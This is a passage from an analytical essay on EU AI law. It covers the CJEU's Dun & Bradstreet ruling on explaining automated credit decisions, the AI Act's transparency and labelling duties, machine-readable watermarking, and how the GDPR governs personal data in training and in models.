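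In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, despite the refusal. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision considered the agency's existing answer sufficient, so CK went back to court.

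The Vienna court's expert proposed that the agency disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also proposed that it supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule to others.

The CJEU set a different test. CK was entitled to an explanation, in a concise and intelligible form, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard, because most people could not understand them. The company must still explain its processing, however complex it is. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press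 summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how it used them.

The binding law on explanations has become stricter than the voluntary Guidelines. The expert group accepted records and audits where an organisation could not explain an output. Under the GDPR, a company that takes a solely automated decision must still explain it. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because a company can test how changes in the data affect the result without understanding every calculation inside the model.

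Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access where it would compromise such a secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion. A company that considers information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore see less than the authority or court does, and has to trust its assessment of the rest. Article 86 of the AI Act has no equivalent procedure. A court could apply the same balancing there, but the ruling concerns only the GDPR.

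Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so the Court's broad reading of the GDPR reduces the number of cases it covers. It probably matters most for decisions in which an employee plays a real part, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply to them.

### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan in 2028. The bank uses new scoring software from an outside provider, and a loan officer reads the score, considers the file and refuses the loan. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment, so the system is high-risk and the delayed rules apply by then. The table shows what each party can obtain.

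| Who | What they can obtain | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Notice that the bank uses the system | Act, Article 26 |
| Applicant | The role of the score and the main elements of the refusal | Act, Article 86 |
| Applicant | Their personal data, including the score | GDPR, Article 15 |
| Applicant | The logic involved, if the decision was solely automated | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 |
| Applicant | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision was solely automated and rested on contract or consent | GDPR, Article 22 |
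| Bank | Instructions for use, with accuracy, limits and help in interpreting scores | Act, Article 13 |
| Bank | The logs under its control | Act, Article 26 |
| Financial supervisor | Technical documentation, logs and the data sets used for training and testing | Act, Articles 11, 21 and 74 |
| Data protection authority | All the personal data and information it needs for its tasks | GDPR, Article 58 |

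The financial supervisor is involved because the Act normally makes it responsible for AI systems that banks use in their financial services. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other methods. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain documents too. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the 2026 amendment routes their requests through the market surveillance authority, which here would be the financial supervisor. If the documents are not enough to establish discrimination, these bodies can ask the supervisor to organise a test of the system.

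The Act gives the applicant no right to the technical documentation, the instructions, the training data or the code. The bank has no right to most of the provider's file either, so the quality of its explanation is limited by the instructions, the logs and whatever information it negotiated in the contract.

The applicant's rights depend on how the decision is made. If the software refuses the loan with no human involvement, the GDPR entitles the applicant to information about the logic involved and usually to a human review. If a credit agency calculates the score and the bank relies heavily on it, the agency must explain the score even if a loan officer made the final decision. The EU's separate consumer credit rules, in Directive (EU) 2023/2225, also give borrowers rights when a lender assesses them automatically, and these rights, like those under the GDPR, take precedence over Article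 86.

An invented scoring rule shows what a useful explanation might contain. Each applicant starts with 500 points, gains one point for every €100 of monthly income and loses 60 for each missed payment in the past two years. The bank lends to people with at least 520. An applicant who earns €2,400 a month and has one missed payment on record scores:

500 + 24 − 60 = 464

Without the missed payment, the score would have been 524 and the bank would have lent the money. If the record is wrong, the applicant knows what to dispute. But the bank could also truthfully answer that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of €8,000 a month, since another 56 points would require another €5,600. That answer also describes a change in the data that would have led to a different result, but it is almost useless to the applicant. The Court asked for relevant information, which should favour the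 first answer, but it did not specify which changes a company has to mention.

### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Both the expert group and the CJEU value explanations mainly as a means of contesting decisions. The CJEU reasoned that people could not fully use their right to contest a decision until they understood the reasons for it. This is convincing where the system used wrong information about the person, as in the example of the missed payment. The expert group's "cannot" is slightly too strong, since an applicant who gets no explanation can still send in new payslips and ask the bank to reconsider, although they have to guess what to send.

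An explanation has to arrive in time to be useful, and CK was still in dispute over hers in February 2025, more than five years after a court had found in her favour. Someone with the power to change the decision also has to listen to the person affected. The GDPR provides for this in many solely automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act does not. If a loan officer took part in refusing a loan, the applicant may receive a clear explanation but have no right under either law to a second decision.

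Individual explanations are also poor at revealing discrimination. An applicant may learn that their postcode lowered their score, but finding out whether the system disadvantages an ethnic group requires comparing many people's results. The Viennese expert's list of other scores would have helped with such comparisons, but the CJEU left the authority or court to decide how much of other people's data CK could see. The records that the Act gives to regulators are more useful for detecting discrimination than an explanation to the applicant.

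Some critics doubt that explanations of complex models are worth much, partly because an explanation may not be faithful to the model. Tools that explain a black box often build a simpler approximation of its behaviour around a single case, and the factors that matter in the approximation may not be the ones that mattered in the model. CK's case is recent evidence that people can receive a wrong explanation, since the information she got pointed towards approval. It also shows that the recipient may be unable to tell a true explanation from a false one. It does not show that complex models are impossible to explain, because the cause was apparently a mismatch between the score the agency disclosed and the one it had supplied to the operator.

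The other problem is making explanations useful to lay people. Sovrano and colleagues argue that a single fixed explanation fails in any complicated field. A short one leaves out what some readers need, and a complete one makes them search through hundreds of mostly irrelevant pages. They argue that a tool that automatically tailors the explanation does not solve this, because it is another automated system that may itself need explaining.

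Sovrano and colleagues propose letting people build their own explanations. A person starts with a short account, chooses what to look at next and continues until satisfied. In their example, a father in Italy asks a messaging service to delete his 14-year-old son's account and an automated system refuses. He could explore the rule that applied, the facts about his son's age and the reason Italian law overrides the GDPR's default age of 16. This works because the system follows written rules, so the chain of reasons exists before anyone asks for it. They count a process as explainable only if it has a clear symbolic representation of this kind, which a neural network lacks.

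The Court's suggestion about changed data works better for black boxes. A bank can remove the missed payment from the applicant's file, run the system again and see whether the result changes. An authority with access to the system can repeat the check, so nobody has to rely on the bank's account or on an approximation of the model. The method explains little about why a missed payment counts so heavily, and the result may no longer hold once the provider updates the software. To give a fuller explanation, a bank can choose an interpretable model from the start, but neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires it to.

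## Transparency as disclosure to the public

An explanation under Article 86 comes only after a decision. The expert group also said people have a right to know from the start when they are dealing with an AI system. It said such a system should not present itself as human, and that people should be able to choose to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights require it.

In Article 50 of the Act, the legislators turned the right to know into a duty to disclose, but they did not create a general right to a human alternative. Someone who phones a benefits office and reaches an AI voice assistant must be told that it is AI, but nothing in the Act entitles them to speak to an employee. The nearest equivalent is the GDPR's right to human intervention in some automated decisions, which people can use only after the decision has been made.

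### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 places two duties on providers and two on deployers.

| Situation | Who must act | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | The use of AI is obvious |
| A system generates or alters audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
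| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None apart from crime |
| Someone uses AI to make a deepfake, or a published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Lighter disclosure for art and satire; texts under human review and editorial responsibility |

All four duties also have exceptions for detecting and investigating crime. The duties apply to open-source systems too, though the Act otherwise exempts most of these.

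The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, provide most of the detail on how to read the article. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

### Chatbots and agents

The first duty covers only direct interaction. If a customer service employee uses AI to help write a reply to a customer, the customer is still dealing with the employee and need not be told about the AI. The scoring software in the loan example also falls outside the duty, because the applicant never interacts with it directly. The applicant has to rely on the bank's separate notice under Article 26 to learn about the software.

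In most cases, the European Commission considers it enough to tell users once, prominently and at the start, that they are interacting with AI. It expects reminders where users may become emotionally attached, as with AI companions, or are more likely to be misled, as with financial or health advice. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the disclosure duty, nor does calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that it uses a language model.

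AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. The second disclosure goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system.

Providers need not give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In the Commission's view, a coding assistant available only to professional developers meets this test, but a lifelike robotic pet does not. If the general public can use a system, including children or people with disabilities for whom its nature is less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception. This restriction is difficult to reconcile with the article, which takes a well-informed person as its standard, and a provider could challenge it in court. Few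 are likely to do so, since complying may take only a sentence on the screen.

### People whom a system observes

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Biometric categorisation systems use such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. People may not know that either system is being used on them, so Article 50 requires the deployer to tell them.

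The European Commission gives the example of a notice at each entrance to a museum exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The Act requires the museum to tell visitors that the system is operating, but not why. It also gives visitors who object no choice except to stay out. Whether the museum may scan faces at all depends mainly on data protection law and the Act's bans.

### Deepfakes and published text

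The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can count, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so the definition covers some ordinary advertising, such as an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is.

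People must be able to see or hear the label on a deepfake without special software. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. A film studio still has to disclose that it has digitally recreated a dead actor, but it does not have to put a banner across each scene.

The duty is much narrower for text. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the review to include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. If an editor approves an article and an AI system then changes its substance, the exception no longer applies.

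A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without telling its readers, provided that an editor has properly checked it. Here the legislators relied on someone taking responsibility for the content instead of on disclosure to readers. This is not clearly a retreat from the Guidelines, because the right they describe concerns interaction with an AI system, and reading an article may not count as interaction.

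The Act places no labelling duty on private individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, or on platforms that only distribute content made by others. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels and marks, but the Act does not require them to. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that such content creates.

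### How machine-readable marking works

The marking duty covers far more content than the labelling duty, but software, not people, reads the marks. The provider's marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can meet these standards. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found the code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

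The drafters concluded that no single technique is usually good enough, so signatories must normally apply two techniques to audio, images, video and text in file formats that can hold metadata.

The first is digitally signed metadata, a note attached to the file to record that AI generated or altered the content. The provider signs the note with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone has tampered with the note. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the only technology that meets the code's description is C2PA, an open standard for recording where media came from. But metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot of a picture, for example, does not include the note attached to the original file.

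The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. In an image, this can be a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see but which a detector can find. It is harder to remove from the image than metadata.

Text has no pixels, so a watermark has to affect the choice of words. The code does not prescribe a method, but one well-known approach works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red". The division changes from token to token.
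2. The software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green token.
3. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, about half should be green.

If the method raises the green share to 65 percent, a text of 200 tokens will have about 130 green ones, compared with an average of 100 in unmarked text. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, so the count is more than four standard deviations above average. Fewer than one in ten thousand unmarked texts would reach it by chance. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share gives 13 green ones, compared with an average of 10. About 13 percent of unmarked texts would have at least 13, so flagging texts on that evidence would wrongly implicate many human writers.

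The code treats text differently from other content. It exempts very short text and requires a watermark for plain text longer than 200 tokens, while accepting that the result may be less reliable than for very long text. The watermark is the only layer of marking because plain text cannot carry metadata. Bontcheva and colleagues also allow providers to restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities, because its results could mislead others. A member of the public who suspects that a chatbot wrote a product review may therefore be unable to check.

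Some output needs no mark. The European Commission excludes source code, as well as translation, spelling correction and the removal of red-eye from photographs, which it treats as minor edits. A summary needs a mark, as does a photograph from which AI has removed a person in a way that changes the photograph's meaning.

### What the marks can reveal

A mark is useful only if people can read it, so the code requires each signatory to offer a detection tool, normally free of charge. Smaller providers may charge heavy users. Providers must delete any submitted file immediately after checking it.

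Each detection tool looks for its own provider's marks. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reprints IPTC's analysis, notes that fact-checkers currently have to try one provider's system after another. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for instance by adding a publicly readable signpost to the content showing which detector to use.

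Even then, a negative result will not prove that a person made the content. The content may come from a generator that does not mark its output, or someone may have removed the marks. Tools that look for traces of AI without relying on marks could help, but the drafters judged them too immature to meet the legal standard.

The public also has to look for the information. Article 50 requires that people receive it by the time they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission takes this to mean when someone opens the detection tool to verify the content. Someone who does not suspect a picture, and so does not check it, will not receive the information unless the picture is a deepfake and the deployer has labelled it.

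By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). The section on marking had 103 signatories and the section on labelling had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. The marking signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, are not on the list. The labelling signatories include many advertising agencies and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties, but they must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

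The grace period for older generators ended on 2 December, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. It does not apply to content generated before 2 August 2026. However, a deployer who publishes AI-generated text on or after 2 August 2026 must label it, even if it was generated earlier, unless the editorial exception applies.

### What the public learns about general-purpose models

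Article 50 applies to systems such as chatbots. The models underneath them have their own rules in Article 53, which requires three kinds of disclosure to three audiences:

- **Authorities.** The provider must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this file to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- **Companies that build on the model.** They must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
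- **The public.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two obligations unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. As with high-risk systems, the authorities receive the most detailed information and must keep it confidential.

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. The provider describes the types of data and their sources, including public data sets, licensed material, user data and content collected from the web. For web content, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of material taken from each, though smaller companies can list fewer.

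A large newspaper can use such a list to find out whether a company trained a model on its site, which may help it enforce its copyright. The owner of a small website may learn nothing, because the company could have used a site below the cut-off without listing it. The list also covers domains, not individual works or people, so someone cannot use it to find out whether the training data included their photographs or old forum posts.

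A separate code of practice from July 2025 covers general-purpose models. Its short transparency chapter deals mainly with disclosure to authorities and to companies building on the models. Signatories fill in a standard form with details such as the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The form indicates which items are for these companies and which are only for authorities. Signatories keep the documentation up to date, retain old versions for ten years and publish contact details for requests. The code encourages them to consider making parts of the form public but does not require it.

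The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta later signed the marking code, which suggests that it objected to the particular commitments for models rather than to codes of practice in general.

Outsiders can see only one of the three disclosures, the public summary, so they can judge little of a company's compliance. A company that has not published a summary may still be complying with the law, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

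### The public database of high-risk systems

The Act also creates an EU database in which the public can look up high-risk systems. Under Article 49, the provider of a system listed in Annex III must register itself and the system before selling it. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public.

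Most private deployers do not have to register their use of a system. In the loan example, the applicant could find the scoring software in the database but could not learn there that the bank uses it. The database may be more useful to journalists and researchers, who can survey which products exist and which public bodies use them.

A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must also register it. The provider makes this decision itself and so avoids most of the Act's duties, but a public entry gives others a chance to notice a doubtful claim. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in order to reduce paperwork. The requirement appears to have survived, since other paragraphs of Article 49 still refer to it in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act. The database will contain little for some time because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

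### Whether labels protect people

The Commission expects disclosure to reduce deception and manipulation and to help people decide how much to trust what they see. Experiments on AI labels only partly support this expectation.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they would share it.

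This result counts against relying on labels to stop manipulation at scale, one of the purposes the Commission gives for Article 50. The label can still be useful, though. An argument's soundness does not depend on who wrote it, so people who knew its origin and were still persuaded may have been reasoning well.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI system had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.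 A label that explained how much AI had contributed might reduce this doubt, and the finding gives the Act's exception for properly edited text a reasonable basis.

Labelling a deepfake gives the person it depicts only weak protection, because viewers may believe the warning and still be influenced by the video. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many of those who had been warned still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who accepted that the video was fake.

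None of these experiments tested the notice at the start of a chatbot conversation, where disclosure may matter more. Someone who learns that a companion or adviser is a machine can decide whether to use it and what to confide in it.

All the participants who were meant to see a label got one. Outside an experiment, a fraudster who clones a voice to get money will not add a label, and can choose a generator that leaves no mark. If people come to expect labels on AI content, they may trust the fraudster's recording more because it has none.

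## Privacy and data governance

The expert group's third requirement, "privacy and data governance", combines three different ideas.

- **Privacy** is a sphere of life free from intrusion, such as a person's home, family life, body and correspondence.
- **Data protection** is the body of rules on how organisations handle information about identifiable people.
- **Data governance** is control over the quality, origin and use of data, whether or not the data concern people.

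Privacy, data protection and data governance are distinct. Someone who looks through a neighbour's window invades her privacy without processing any data. A payroll office that lists salaries invades nobody's privacy, but data protection law still limits how long it may keep the list. Data governance also covers data that is not about people, as when an engineer deletes faulty readings from a wind turbine's records. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8, but it contains no right to well-governed data.

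### How the Guidelines connect the three

The expert group linked privacy to the prevention of harm, one of the Guidelines' four principles, rather than making it a separate principle. It also called privacy a fundamental right that AI particularly affects. Treating privacy as a right means that a company cannot defend secret monitoring by pointing out that nobody suffered from it, as it could if privacy mattered only because losing it causes harm.

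The requirement has three parts. The first, on privacy and data protection, covers both the information people give a system and what the system infers about them. The group warned that records of people's behaviour may allow AI to infer their sexual orientation, religion or political views. Under the second, developers should deal with errors and biases in their data before training, and guard against malicious data that could change how a system behaves. Under the third, organisations should set out who may access personal data and in what circumstances.

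The High-Level Expert Group on AI joined privacy and data governance because protecting privacy requires good data governance. An organisation cannot keep data confidential if it doesn't know what data it holds or who has access to it. But the two aims can also conflict, because more complete records often make a system more accurate while revealing more about the people in them.

Recital 27 of the Act shortens this to two points: AI systems should comply with privacy and data protection rules, and the data they process should meet high standards of quality and integrity. The recital doesn't mention inferences or access, and it treats privacy as compliance with rules in other laws.

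### What Article 2(7) leaves to the GDPR

Article 2(7) of the AI Act makes the same approach binding. EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act does not affect the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act contains two exceptions. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias, and Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects in a test environment supervised by an authority.

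A company that trains scoring software on customers' records has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR. Complying with the Act does not give it permission to use the records. According to Recital 63, the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless one of its provisions specifically does so.

The AI Act refers to the GDPR in a few of its obligations. When a provider declares that a high-risk system conforms to the Act, it must also state that the system complies with the GDPR if the system processes personal data. Deployers must use the provider's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's procedure for examining risky processing in advance. These provisions help companies comply with data protection law, but the GDPR still sets the substantive rules.

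### Article 10 step by step

Article 10 of the AI Act, "Data and data governance", applies to high-risk systems. It is mainly a rule about data quality, though it also includes provisions on bias.

1. **The provider identifies the data sets the article covers.** Training data set the model's internal values. Validation data help developers tune it and check that it has not merely learned its examples by heart. Testing data provide an independent check before sale. If a system does not learn from data, only the testing data have to meet the requirements.
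2. **It manages how the data come into being.** The provider's practices must cover design choices, how it collected the data and where they came from. For personal data, they must also cover the original purpose of collection. Labelling, cleaning, updating and combining the data fall under the same duty.
3. **It states its assumptions.** The provider must set out what the data are supposed to measure. Missed payments, for example, might stand for unwillingness to pay, or only for a month without work.
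4. **It looks for gaps.** It must assess whether suitable data exist in sufficient quantity, identify shortcomings that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A bank's loan records have a typical gap: they do not show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
5. **It checks the result.** The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom deployers will use the system. A combination of data sets can meet these criteria even if no single one does.
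6. **It fits the data to the setting.** The data must take account of the place, context and behaviour for which the provider intends the system. Software trained only on German borrowers may not suit Portuguese ones.

Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but does not specify how much uncertainty is acceptable, so the provider or a technical standard has to decide. Suppose a provider has loan records for 9,800 employees and 200 self-employed people, and 10 percent of borrowers in each group defaulted. The 95 percent margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points for the employees. For the self-employed it is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 4.2 points, so their true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent. The provider would need about 800 records of self-employed borrowers to halve that margin.

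It also does not settle whether the provider may collect the other 600 records. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose. The provider could reasonably argue that the Act makes a representative sample necessary, but it would still need a legal ground for using each record and would have to consider whether fewer details would be enough.

Conversely, a provider could meet every quality criterion in Article 10 with accurate, complete and representative medical records that it had no right to use. Using them would still breach the GDPR, and the provider would have to document where they came from, which might help an authority discover the breach. The GDPR already applies to such data, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply.

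### The bans that protect privacy

The Act protects privacy most directly by banning some practices outright. Four of the bans in Article 5 are especially relevant.

| What the Act bans | What the ban does not cover |
|---|---|
| AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV | Targeted searches; scraping text or voices |
| Using biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Inferring the same traits from purchases or posts; labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
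| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses; customers in a shop |
| Generating realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent | Edits that expose no more of the person's body and do not change the nature of a sexual act |

The first three bans have applied since February 2025. They are stricter than a balancing test, because a company cannot justify scraping faces by showing that its database is useful or secure. They are also narrow. The expert group worried about what AI could infer from records of behaviour, but the second ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company that guesses someone's sexual orientation from the videos they watch does not breach this ban, though the GDPR restricts such processing. The ban also omits inferences about health, which the GDPR treats as sensitive.

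In its guidance, the Commission interprets the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban would therefore apply to software that detects boredom in employees' voices during a staff meeting, but not to software that looks for resentment in their emails, which an employee might find more intrusive. The Commission's interpretation is not binding, and the text of the ban does not mention biometric data.

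The fourth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers providers as well as deployers. A provider breaches it by selling a system made to produce such images. A provider also breaches the ban if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images from it without significant technical changes. The maker of a general image generator can therefore comply by building in effective safeguards, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system to make such material.

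A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate for purely personal purposes is not a deployer and so does not breach the Act, though the company that sold the tool may. The pupil may still face criminal liability, because a 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

### Whether the Act gives privacy little weight

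Apart from the bans, which include limits on live facial recognition by police, the Act contains little about privacy. None of the main requirements for high-risk systems focuses on it. The omission is most noticeable in the chapter on general-purpose models, which requires providers to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law but not one for personal data. Text collected from the web contains a lot of both copyrighted material and personal data, so someone who read only the Act might conclude that the legislators cared more about copyright than privacy.

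The opposing argument starts from Article 2(7). The GDPR applies to every AI system that processes personal data, including the minimal-risk systems that the Act hardly regulates. It gives people the right to see their data, have errors corrected, object to some uses and claim compensation for damage. Companies that breach its basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for most duties in the Act. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, contrasts the Act, a product safety law, with the GDPR, which directly protects fundamental rights. On this view, repeating the GDPR in the Act would have produced two versions of the same rules, with different authorities applying them.

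This second argument better explains why the Act says so little about privacy, and it means that counting the Act's privacy provisions underestimates the protection people have. The GDPR still leaves gaps, however. It binds organisations that decide how to process personal data, not companies that only sell the tools, and it exempts individuals acting only for personal purposes. A pupil who uses an app to make fake nude images from photographs of people could therefore fall outside it, and so could the app's maker if the app runs entirely on the pupil's phone. The new ban applies to the maker, which shows that legislators could strengthen privacy through product law when they chose to.

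Enforcement is another weakness. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a database of scraped faces, €30.5 million under the GDPR. The GDPR therefore already prohibited much of what the Act's scraping ban covers. The ban adds a clearer rule and a higher maximum fine, but a company with no offices or assets in the EU is no easier to punish under the Act.

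### Personal data inside a language model

The division between the two laws is harder to apply to personal data that a language model has memorised. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by adjusting billions of numbers. None of these numbers is itself a person's address, but the model can still learn to reproduce a passage word for word, especially if the passage appeared many times in the training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce one person's name, postal address, email address and phone number.

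Data protection authorities disagreed about what this means in law. The Hamburg authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it contains only fragments of words and the relations between them. In September 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. The board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.

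In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

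The board did not put a number on "insignificant", and a low rate of disclosure per answer can still produce many disclosures. For example, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day and reveals someone's phone number in one of every million would do so about 100 times a day. Companies can support a claim of anonymity by showing that they limited the personal data they collected, made people harder to identify and tested the model against attempts to extract data, but authorities decide case by case.

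If personal data went into the training, the developer also needed a legal ground for using them. Asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical, so companies usually rely on "legitimate interest", which requires three steps:

1. **The interest.** It must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The amount of personal data matters here.
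3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

If a woman once posted her phone number on a public forum to sell a sofa, the third step would depend partly on whether she could reasonably expect a company to train a model on her post. The factors the EDPB lists include the forum's privacy settings, her relationship with the company and whether she knows that the post is still online. The company can shift the balance in its favour by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires.

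If a company had no legal ground for using personal data to train a model, the consequences for the finished model depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

| Situation | Consequence for later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the developer runs it | Authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful |
| The model retains personal data and another company runs it | Authorities consider whether that company properly checked how the developer trained the model |
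| The developer makes the model truly anonymous before use | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the original breach should not affect it |

An airline that builds a chatbot on another company's model should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach of data protection law. How thorough these checks must be depends on the risks of the airline's own use. Business customers therefore have a reason to demand information about training, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models may help them get it.

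The last row is the most debatable, because a company could train a model unlawfully, remove the traces of personal data and go on profiting from it. One argument for the board's position is that a law on personal data has little to regulate once the data are gone. Authorities can still punish the original breach and order the deletion of a data set or even a model, so whether unlawful training is profitable depends on whether they use these powers.

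The Act would do little for the woman with the sofa. Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, and the public summary of training content would not mention her post. The GDPR gives her a right to object and, in some circumstances, to have her data erased. Erasure is difficult because removing her number from the model is much harder than blocking it in a chatbot's answers.

### Guidance since the Opinion

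In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and two colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the confirmation that companies can rely on legitimate interest, but wrote that organisations had hoped for practical solutions and were only "partway there". Assessing each model separately suits the variety of models, but developers have to decide how to train a model before any authority has assessed it.

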